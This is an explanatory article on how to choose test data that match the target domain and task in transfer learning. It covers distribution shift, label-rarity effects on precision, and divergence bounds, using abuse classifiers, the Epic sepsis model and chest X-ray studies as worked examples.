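# Choosing test data that match the target domain and task in transfer learning

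## What a test score estimates

Transfer learning means building a machine-learning model from one body of data and using it on another, usually because labelled examples of the second are scarce or expensive. Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning* gives some typical examples. A model trained on labelled university web pages classifies the pages of a new website. A system that locates phones indoors by Wi-Fi signal strength is trained on data from one device and used on another. A classifier trained on reviews of some products predicts whether reviews of a different product are favourable. Each of these models needs testing before anyone relies on it, and the quality of the test depends on how closely the test data match the data the model will handle in use.

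*Machine Learning Yearning* (Andrew Ng, 2018) illustrates a bad match between test data and target domain with a hypothetical mobile app that finds the cat pictures among its users' uploads. The team downloads pictures of cats and other things from various websites, trains a detector on a random 70% of them and tests it on the remaining 30%. The detector does well on both parts but badly after the app launches, because users upload pictures taken with their phones, which tend to be blurrier, darker and lower in resolution than website pictures. Ng gives no figures, but the mistake is easy to make. The random split ensured that the model had never seen the test pictures, but those pictures still came from websites rather than from users' phones.

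Ng recommends development and test sets that resemble the future data on which the system needs to perform well, even if the training data look different. For example, a team building an app for users' cat pictures can ask friends for phone pictures before launch, then switch to real uploads afterward. If that is impossible, Ng says the team can start with website images, as long as it knows that the system may not generalize.

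### Domains, tasks and target risk

A domain is a population of data, such as the scans from one hospital or the comments on one website. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over pairs (X, Y), where X is an input and Y its correct label. A source domain is one that the model learned from, and the target domain is the one it will be used on. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) define domains this way in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying how models perform when conditions change. Pan and Yang use the word more narrowly, for the inputs alone (the feature space and the distribution P(X)). They treat the labels and the relation P(Y | X) between input and label as part of the task. The wider sense is more useful for testing because a target risk depends on inputs and labels together, but the older literature generally uses the narrower one.

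The task consists of what the model must output for each input and the rule for deciding whether that output is correct. For the cat app, the output is "cat" or "not cat", and the rule must determine whether a lion or a drawing of a cat counts as a cat.

Model builders divide their data into three sets. They run the learning algorithm on the training set, use the development set (often called the validation set) to choose between models or settings, and use the test set only to measure the model they chose. Once test scores start to influence those choices, the test set becomes a second development set.

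Ng also wants the development and test sets to come from the same distribution. Suppose the cat app has users in the US, India, China and elsewhere, and the team puts the US and Indian pictures in the development set and the rest in the test set. The team will then spend its effort on half of its markets. If the test score is lower than the development score, the team cannot easily tell why. It may have tuned the detector too closely to the development pictures, or the test pictures may be harder or merely different.

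A loss is a number for how bad an output is, given the correct label. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. The target risk of a model f is its expected loss over the target domain:

R_T(f) = E_T[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here f(X) is the model's output for the input X, and E_T is the average over pairs (X, Y) from the target domain. For the cat app, with a loss of 0 or 1, the target risk is the share of future uploads that the detector gets wrong. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) aim to estimate the target risk before launch. Their definition does not fix the model or the loss, so f can be a deep network or a language model that assigns scores, and the evaluator need not know how it works.

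### Which population the average describes

Nobody can compute the target risk directly, because most of the uploads do not exist yet. What a tester can compute is an average over n labelled test examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x_1), y_1) + … + loss(f(x_n), y_n)]

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together let this average estimate an expected loss. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them that, by the law of large numbers, the average is likely to be close to the expected loss. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. For instance, reusing a test set while developing a model does not always ruin the estimate, though it can widen the margin of error considerably.

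The second condition requires a single distribution, which need not be the one we care about. Assuming Ng's team had enough pictures, it met all three conditions and so got a sound estimate of the detector's error on website pictures. Ten times as many website pictures would have given a more precise estimate of that same error. To apply the estimate to phone pictures, the team also had to assume that the detector does about as well on them as on website pictures, which was false.

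StatLect's *Domain shift*, a lecture from an online statistics textbook, describes the problem in terms of background conditions. Economic data from one period, for example, reflect the policies and market structure of that period. A random test split gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss under the conditions in which somebody collected the data. It may give a biased estimate of the expected loss in production. "May" is the right word, since a model can happen to err equally often in both places. Koh and colleagues found several such cases, including sentiment classification across different categories of Amazon product, and left them out of WILDS because performance hardly dropped. (WILDS is therefore poor evidence on how often a shift does harm. Its makers selected for harm.)

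Sometimes the way people gather data creates a population that exists nowhere else. The textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the startup used samples from university students as healthy controls. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, including on a randomly held-out test set. But the students also differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, diet and much else, and these differences would not separate sick people from healthy ones so clearly in a clinic.

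Missing labels can have a similar effect. As Ulichney and Coston point out, a lender has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. A test on those records measures how well the model performs on approved applicants, even if it will be used to assess every applicant.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any difference between the distribution of the training or test data and that of the target domain is a distribution shift. Three special cases have names, and they are easiest to see by splitting the distribution over pairs into factors, which works in two ways:

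p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs that must then classify cartoons of them, where a drawing of a cat should still be labeled "cat".

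Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. In winter, for example, more of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu causes much the same symptoms as in other seasons. The assumption is natural when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Label shift and covariate shift can both hold when the input fully determines the label.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same input has a different correct label or different label probabilities. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so "coke" may mean a cola in one place and any fizzy drink in another. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time.

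These distinctions matter to a tester because unlabelled data can expose only some shifts. In the textbook's extreme case, the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so cats count as dogs and dogs as cats. The model is now wrong wherever it used to be right, and no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal this. To detect the change, someone has to label target examples by the target's own rule.

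Real shifts seldom involve only one kind of change. The cat app looks like a case of covariate shift, since blurring a photo of a cat doesn't change its label. The label frequencies probably also changed, because the team chose how many cat photos to download, while users upload as many as they like.

### A classifier for abusive messages

Suppose a company wants to flag abusive messages in its customer-support chat. It trains a classifier on 60,000 forum posts, 30,000 news comments and 10,000 product reviews, all labelled. For simplicity, assume every message is either short and informal or long and formal. The classifier outputs "abusive" or "not abusive", and each mistake has a loss of 1.

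If the company tests the classifier on a fresh random sample from the same pool, about 60% of the test messages will be forum posts, 30% news comments and 10% reviews. Koh and colleagues write such a pool as a mixture of domains, each with a weight. The expected loss over a mixture is the weighted average of the expected losses over its parts, so the company's score estimates

0.6 × R_forum(f) + 0.3 × R_news(f) + 0.1 × R_reviews(f)

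where R_forum(f) is the expected loss on forum posts, and so on. How useful that number is depends on where the company puts the classifier to work.

If the company only wanted to moderate the news site, the target would be one of the sources. The relevant risk would be R_news(f), which held-out news comments would be enough to estimate. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) make the same argument for medicine in *Targeted validation*, using T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If Hospital A in Manchester wants to use the model and the development data already represent its patients, a thorough test within those data may be enough, and testing at other hospitals would add little. If Hospital B in London wants to use the same model, it needs a new validation, even though the model is unchanged. Sperrin and colleagues therefore object to calling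 any model "validated" without naming the population. They also note that a model is always used after it is tested, so even Hospital A's later patients may differ from those in the test data.

A site that hosted all three kinds of message in other proportions would be a new mixture of the sources. Say reviews make up 70% of its messages, news comments 20% and forum posts 10%. The company can then recombine the scores it already has:

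0.1 × R_forum(f) + 0.2 × R_news(f) + 0.7 × R_reviews(f)

This works only if the company kept a separate score for each source, and only if reviews on the new site resemble the old reviews and the same is true of the other sources. It also gives the most weight to the source with the fewest test messages. Koh and colleagues call this situation subpopulation shift, and they typically judge a model by its worst domain instead of its average. One of their datasets consists of online comments with demographic groups as the domains, where a good average could easily hide bad results for a small group.

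The support chat is a new domain, so R_chat(f) does not appear in the pooled sum, and reweighting the forum posts, news comments and reviews may not reproduce it. Koh and colleagues call this problem domain generalization. Their examples include finding tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data and identifying animals in pictures from new camera traps. They keep the new domains fairly similar to the old ones because the problem would otherwise be intractable.

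Some test sets mix new domains with familiar ones. In the WILDS satellite images, the years are new, but the regions are familiar ones in new proportions. In *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) started with a detector trained on comments from Zhihu and Weibo. They then built a new test set from those two platforms and two unfamiliar ones, Xiaohongshu and Tieba.

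In the company's chat, all the named shifts could occur at once. The rule for abuse may also be stricter: "you people are useless" might pass on a forum but count as abuse when a customer types it to a support agent. Such a difference can lower a classifier's score. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a classifier's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight, fell from 0.795 on its own English test set to 0.431 on another English dataset. They attribute the drop mainly to annotation standards, because the first dataset centres on open profanity and insults while the second also includes indirect discriminatory remarks. Their experiment cannot isolate that cause, because label frequencies also differed greatly. About 88% of the English comments in the second dataset were offensive, against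 roughly a third in the training data.

Abuse may also be rarer or more common in the chat than on the forum. Even if the company applied the same rule everywhere, customers in a hurry may send a larger share of short, informal messages than the training pool contains. The error in the pooled score then depends on how much the classifier's error rate differs between short and long messages.

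## How a mismatched test set distorts the score

The company has two candidate models for its support chat. Model A gets 20% of short messages and 5% of long ones wrong, while Model B gets 12% of short messages and 8% of long ones wrong. Assume for now that these rates are the same wherever the messages come from, so the pooled test set and the chat differ only in their mix of lengths. Short messages make up 20% of the test set and 70% of the chat.

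| | Error on short messages | Error on long messages | Error on pooled test set (20% short) | Error in the chat (70% short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 5% | 8.0% | 15.5% |
| Model B | 12% | 8% | 8.8% | 10.8% |

The last two columns are weighted averages. Model A's error rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8.0% on the test set and 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5% in the chat, so it will make almost twice as many mistakes as the company expects. The test set also ranks the models in the wrong order. It leads the company to pick Model A, which gets 155 of every 1,000 chat messages wrong, while Model B would get 108 wrong. A bigger test set from the same pool would only make it more certain that Model A scores better on the test.

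In this example, the gap between a model's error in the chat and its test score has a simple form:

gap = (share of short messages in the chat − share in the test set) × (error on short messages − error on long messages)

The mismatch changes Model A's score by 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. Model B's error rates on short and long messages are closer together, so the same mismatch changes its score by only 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If the company knows the proportions of short and long messages in the chat, it can correct the score by weighting the test messages to match.

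A test set can match the target data less closely when it is used to pick the better model than when it is used to measure a model's error. Model A beats Model B only when short messages make up less than 3/11 (about 27%) of the total. A test set with 50% short messages would have ranked Model B first, with an error of 10.0% against 12.5% for Model A, but it would still have understated both models' errors in the chat.

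In practice, a mismatched test set can reverse the ranking of two models. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech detectors on 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries, with each tweet labelled by three annotators. It compared the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is high when a detector ranks hateful tweets above the rest. On a pool of Spanish academic datasets, the best open-source detector scored 54.9% and Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring toxic language, scored 50.9%. On the Spanish tweets from that day, the open-source detector scored 11.6% and Perspective 34.1%. The two also changed places in Indonesian and Arabic, but not in English, French, German or Portuguese. Some of the open-source detectors may have been trained on datasets in the academic pool,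 which would explain part of their lead there.

### Rare abuse and precision

Label shift distorts only some measures. For example, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% flags 90% of abusive messages and passes 95% of acceptable ones. Under pure label shift, the mix of messages within each class stays the same, so neither rate changes. But precision, the share of flagged messages that are abusive, can change greatly.

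Suppose the company tests the detector on 10,000 messages, half of them abusive. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 abusive messages and 250 of the 5,000 acceptable ones, for a precision of 4,500/4,750, or 94.7%. Now suppose only 1% of chat messages are abusive. Out of 10,000, the detector flags 90 of the 100 abusive messages and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Its precision is 90/585, or 15.4%, so more than four in five flags are false alarms, rather than the roughly one in nineteen the moderators expected.

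If π is the share of abusive messages, the general formula is

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

The error rate moves the other way. The detector makes 750 mistakes on the balanced test set and 505 in the chat, so its error rate improves from 7.5% to 5.05%. The same test set was too optimistic about precision and too pessimistic about the error rate. (A detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of just 1% in the chat, which is a good reason not to judge detectors of rare things by error rate.)

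Researchers often use test sets rich in positives because random sampling turns up so few. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) reports sensitivity and precision of about 82%, measured on equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets. It also warns that real life probably has thousands of safe tweets for every hateful one. With a thousand safe tweets per hateful one, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.5%.

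*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of drop on Nigerian Twitter. One of its test sets consisted of tweets that the models had scored as likely hate, and half were hateful. In a random sample of about 30,000 tweets, only 0.16% were. Average precision was 83–90% on the test sets with many hateful tweets and 34% on the random sample. The 34% is a rough figure because the random sample contained only about 48 hateful tweets.

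Much of such a drop occurs because average precision depends on the share of hateful tweets in the test set. A detector that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision roughly equal to that share, so about 50% on the first test set and 0.16% on the random sample. A fall from 83–90% to 34% therefore shows that moderators would face many more false alarms than the first score suggested, but not that the detector had become worse at telling hateful tweets from others.

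Rarity seldom explains the whole drop in precision. In the HateDay comparison, average precision across all detectors and languages was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets, of which 0.7% were hateful. Tonneau and colleagues found that about a third of the top 50 tweets in the best detectors' rankings were insults or profanity that did not amount to hate speech. The groups under attack also differed between the academic datasets and the real tweets. Because the content of each class had changed along with its frequency, the formula above would not have predicted the new precision exactly.

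### The same messages under a different rule

Model A's error is 15.5% if the chat and the sources have the same rule for abuse. Suppose instead that 4% of chat messages are acceptable by the sources' rule but abusive by the chat's stricter one, and that Model A passes three-quarters of them. Under the stricter rule, the messages it passes, 3% of the total, change from correct to errors, and the other 1% change from errors to correct. Model A's error rises by 2 points to 17.5%, although neither the messages nor the model's outputs have changed. In general, relabelling 4% of messages can move the error by up to 4 points in either direction.

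Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has several official definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, at one US health care system without showing its output to clinicians. They labelled the same 198,494 hospital visits by three definitions and computed the model's AUC under each. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

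The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in clinical research and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. The number of visits with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The model scored highest under the quality-reporting definition even though it had been trained on the research one. Each definition also dates the onset of sepsis differently, and only the model's scores before onset counted, so the differences in AUC don't reflect concept shift alone. Still, a hospital could report an AUC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model and the same patients.

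### How far off can the score be?

For any loss between 0 and 1, the expected test score and the target risk differ by at most the total variation distance between the test and target distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of examples. In the running example, the difference is largest for short messages, which have a probability of 0.2 in the test set and 0.7 in the chat. The distance is therefore 0.5, provided that short messages have the same distribution in both places and long messages do too.

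Moving 0.5 of the probability from long messages to short ones turns the test distribution into the chat distribution. The bound holds because, in the worst case, the model is right about every long message and wrong about every short one, so this shift raises its error by the full 0.5. Model A's error rate is 5% on long messages and 20% on short ones, so its error rises by only 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075.

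The guarantee is correct but nearly useless here, because with a test score of 8% it allows an error of up to 58% in the chat. We could also calculate the distance only because we assumed that nothing but length differed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can estimate this kind of distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two samples of free text will have hardly any messages in common, so a naive comparison would put the distance near its maximum of 1 even if both came from the same website.

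Their first bound adds twice the total variation distance to the source error, plus a term for differences in labelling. Without such differences, the bound on Model A's error in the chat would be 0.08 + 1.0 = 1.08, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) calls the corresponding terms of a closely related bound "covariate shift" and "posterior drift" (another name for concept shift).

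Ben-David and colleagues' main bound replaces the total variation distance with something that testers can estimate from unlabelled data:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The divergence d depends on a chosen family of classifiers, such as all neural networks of a certain design. Any two classifiers in the family may disagree at different rates on source inputs and target inputs. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs, is ½d. Because ½d reflects only differences between the domains that some pair in the family can detect, it is never larger than the total variation distance. Ben-David and colleagues approximate divergences of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the further apart the domains are.

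The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. If Models A and B both belong to the family, λ is at most 0.196, the sum of Model B's error rates of 8.8% on the source and 10.8% in the chat. But the company does not know the chat error rate until it labels some chat messages.

This gap in the company's knowledge is unavoidable. In the extreme case of concept shift, the inputs stay the same and every label flips. The divergence is zero, yet a classifier with a source error of 5% has a target error of 95%. The bound holds only because λ equals 1, since every classifier's two error rates add up to 1. Ben-David and colleagues are mostly interested in problems where λ is small, such as spam filtering, where users generally agree on what counts as spam. Assuming a small λ is often reasonable, but unlabelled data cannot confirm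 it.

The numbers this bound gives are no better than before. If the family contains two classifiers that disagree exactly on the short messages, ½d is 0.5 and the bound is at least 0.58. Estimating d from samples adds an allowance that grows with the family's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and 100,000 unlabelled messages from each domain, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 2, again above the maximum possible error rate of 1. I would use the bound to work out what must be true for a source score to hold in the target domain, not to estimate the target risk.

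### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on other patients from those two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

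The network's AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The Indiana result was in line with these, and the pooled 0.931 was the outlier, so the drop from the pooled score to the Indiana score does not show that the network got worse outside its original hospitals.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH. AUC measures how often a model scores a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. In the pooled test set, roughly three-quarters of these pairs consisted of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays.

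The network could have done the same. Another network, trained to identify the hospital system, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. A random split does not prevent this, because it can leave the same artefact in both the training and the test data (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*).

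Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the difference in pneumonia rates. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, each with 5% pneumonia overall. When both halves had the same rate, a network trained on them had an AUC of 0.739 on test patients from the two hospital systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test patients and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance probably made the model worse, despite the higher pooled score.

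The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility, so the hospitals also differed in their labelling, not just their patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

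Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. When the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay. Epic had used a large dataset to develop and validate the model, with 405,000 patient encounters according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

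In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traces the gap to two of Epic's labelling choices. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the cases that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but Epic had measured performance on a different task.

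A later result fits this explanation. Dutta and colleagues report that another team tested the same version using diagnosis codes as labels and got an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That team tested it at other hospitals, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

Clinicians' actions can also leak into the inputs. Doctors order tests and treatments when they suspect sepsis, so a model that sees these orders can rank patients well without giving anyone new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received medical tests or treatments. A test of an early warning system has to use only data recorded while a warning would still be useful.

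### When the score is too low

A mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. If the company's test set had been 70% short messages and its chat 20%, Model A's error rate would have been 15.5% on the test but only 8.0% in use. Any test set with too many of the inputs a model often gets wrong will have this effect.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model may be an example of a mismatched test set distorting the score. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic's figures were too low for the last two systems, but each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study did not test exactly the same model that Epic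 had tested.

Wong and colleagues think the mix of patients explains part of the variation in performance. The model did best at the health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals, where more of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department. It did worst at the two specialist centres, which tended to treat more complicated cases.

This effect can be strong within one health care system. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUC under the research definition of sepsis was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of these patients were presumably easy to rank below someone with sepsis. A hospital would overestimate the model's value on the wards if it tested the model on all visits, and would underestimate how well it ranks everyone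 who comes in if it tested only on admitted patients.

The alerts were unreliable even though the AUC was higher than expected. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale. If Michigan had used 37, the threshold at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, instead of 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

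Wrong labels in the test set can also lower a score. Suppose a model errs on 5% of messages and the annotators, independently of the model, mislabel 10%. The measured error is then 14%, because the model is marked wrong both when only the label is wrong (0.95 × 0.10) and when only the model is wrong (0.05 × 0.90). Similarly, Zech and colleagues note that an X-ray model may do better at another hospital if a physician there has picked out clear cases and labelled them by hand.

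A test set of deliberately difficult examples can still overstate how well a model will perform in use. The HateDay comparison included HateCheck, a suite of examples built around known weak points of hate speech detectors. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that difference reflects how rare hateful tweets are, and HateCheck covers only six of the eight languages, but a company that took the HateCheck score as a worst case would have greatly overestimated performance on the random tweets.

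## Specifying the target domain and the task

Model B is the better choice for the support chat because 70% of the chat's messages are short. Evaluators need to find this out, along with much else about the chat, before they collect test data. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that assumptions about where a system will operate often stay implicit in design decisions, such as the choice of training data. Evaluators can't test whether a system still works after a change of context until they have a written description of the context it should work in.

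*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a scheme from software engineering that distinguishes between assumptions about the environment, what the machine must do, and the result people want. Suppose the company wants an error rate of at most 11% in the chat. It assumes that 70% of messages are short, and it specifies a model with Model B's error rates. The error rate in the chat would then be 10.8%, which meets the goal. If 90% of messages turn out to be short, the error rate is 11.6%, and the company misses its goal even though the model meets the specification.

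### What to write down

A description of the target domain starts with who or what produces the inputs, and where, when and through which device or interface. For Ng's cat app, specifying "pictures that users upload from their phones" would have been enough to rule out the website pictures. In a support chat, customers type most of the messages, but the chat may also contain order confirmations, pasted emails and agents' replies. Dates matter too, because a sample from the week before Christmas may contain many complaints about late parcels.

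The unit is whatever receives one score, such as a message, a conversation or a customer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of acceptable messages, and its mistakes are independent. A harmless conversation of ten messages then has a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so the 5% rate greatly understates the problem for a company that acts on whole conversations.

The unit also determines how much context the annotators see. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky one at a time. They acknowledge that whether a reply is rude may depend on the conversation around it. "Same to you", for example, can be friendly or rude depending on the post it answers.

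The labelling rule needs written instructions, a named group of people to apply them and a way to combine their answers. Suppose 40% of qualified annotators would call a message abusive. If three of them label it and the majority decides, it will be labelled abusive 35% of the time. If one vote out of three is enough, the figure is 78%.

The specification then lists the expected share of each subgroup and each label. The share of abusive messages should have its own line because precision depends heavily on it.

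The metric should reflect how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed abusive message is c times as bad as a false alarm. In 10,000 chat messages, the detector from the precision example misses 10 of the 100 abusive ones and raises 495 false alarms, for a weighted error total of 10c + 495. Flagging nothing gives a total of 100c. The detector is therefore worth running only if c is more than 5.5, and a company that doesn't know whether it is can't judge the test result. Ng describes two cat detectors, the more accurate of which occasionally lets pornographic pictures through. Accuracy picks the wrong model here, so Ng proposes a new metric that heavily penalizes letting those pictures through.

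Finally, the document should state what is out of scope. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which include everything except the listed exclusions, from restrictive ones, which include only what they list. A restrictive definition is safer for a test because if the company later adds voice messages to its chat, the old score does not automatically apply to them.

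### Same topic, different task

A test set can contain the right messages and still test the wrong task. Sentiment and abuse, for example, are easy to confuse because both concern unpleasant messages. "My order is three weeks late and I want my money back" is negative but not abusive. "Great, it works now, you moron" is abusive, though the customer is pleased. Suppose that out of 10,000 chat messages, 4,000 are negative and 100 are abusive, and 95 of the abusive ones are also negative. A perfect sentiment classifier, used as an abuse detector, would flag 4,000 messages to catch those 95. It would still get a perfect score if the test set labeled the same messages for sentiment instead of abuse.

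Datasets of abusive language also differ in what they count as abusive. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) reviewed the labels in dozens of these datasets and found no standard definitions. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), a classifier trained on "toxic" Wikipedia comments was 96% accurate on tweets that another dataset labelled "abusive", a similarly broad category, but did poorly on tweets labelled racist, sexist or hateful. The topics also differed, so the definitions only partly explain the results.

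The wording of the question can change the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments, each prohibiting three features. One group of annotators saw only the features and said whether each was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The two methods should logically agree, but the feature answers yielded more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

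The same thing could happen with "Is this message offensive?" and "Does this message break our rules?", but the evidence is weaker for text. Only 3.5% of comments received significantly different labels from the two groups, compared with 37.8% of meals, though with 20 annotators per group the comparison could detect only large differences. Training a small language model on rule judgments instead of judgments about features still improved its accuracy at predicting rule judgments on comments by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. Results on comments varied a good deal between training runs. Balagopalan and colleagues advise anyone who uses a model to enforce rules to test it on rule judgments from the setting where they will use it.

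A model's built-in definition of harm can be hard to override. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta built to screen the prompts and answers of AI systems, on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Using its own categories of harm, it had an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.14. Giving it Bluesky's full policy raised the score to 0.24, but the general-purpose model Meta had built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. The mismatch in categories seems to explain only part of the shortfall. The scores are rough because only 27 of the posts were unsafe.

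Tasks can also differ in output format. Majumdar and colleagues found that one model often labelled adult posts "sexual" where another labelled them "porn". A test with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would score the two models the same on those posts. A platform that blurs one category and removes the other needs a test that distinguishes the two categories.

The decision threshold is part of the task whenever someone acts on the output. Average precision measures only how well a detector ranks examples, but moderators need to know how many false alarms they will get at the threshold they use.

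The point in the workflow matters for a similar reason. A filter that acts before a message reaches an agent has only the conversation so far, while an end-of-day reviewer has all of it. The labels for the Epic sepsis model had a similar timing problem.

### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles use a standard concept, the operational design domain, to state where a system should work. It is the set of conditions they designed the system for, including weather, geography, time of day and type of road. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an automotive standards body, gives the example of a system restricted to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. A low-speed shuttle might instead have fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists.

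In the EU, the design domain helps set the legal safety standard for automated driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the design domain. A system for dry motorways therefore has to be compared with human drivers on dry motorways, not with the average driver, who also handles snow and city junctions.

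The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* suggests that developers may need to restrict the stated conditions further when they cannot show that a system is safe enough in them. The company could do the same with Model A by using it only on long messages. Its error rate would drop from 15.5% to 5%, but it would cover only 30% of the chat.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies the idea outside driving, using the helicopter's flight envelope as the design domain. Nobody can specify the correct weight for every combination of sensor readings, so the requirement is statistical: the average error on data sampled from within the domain must stay below a limit. The estimator must also mark its output as invalid when its inputs fall outside the domain. An abuse classifier could likewise send messages in an unsupported language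 to a human reviewer.

One weakness of the model as a template for test data is that it lists the permitted conditions but not how often each one occurs, and an average error depends on those frequencies. "Short and long customer messages" describes the chat equally well whether 20% or 70% of the messages are short.

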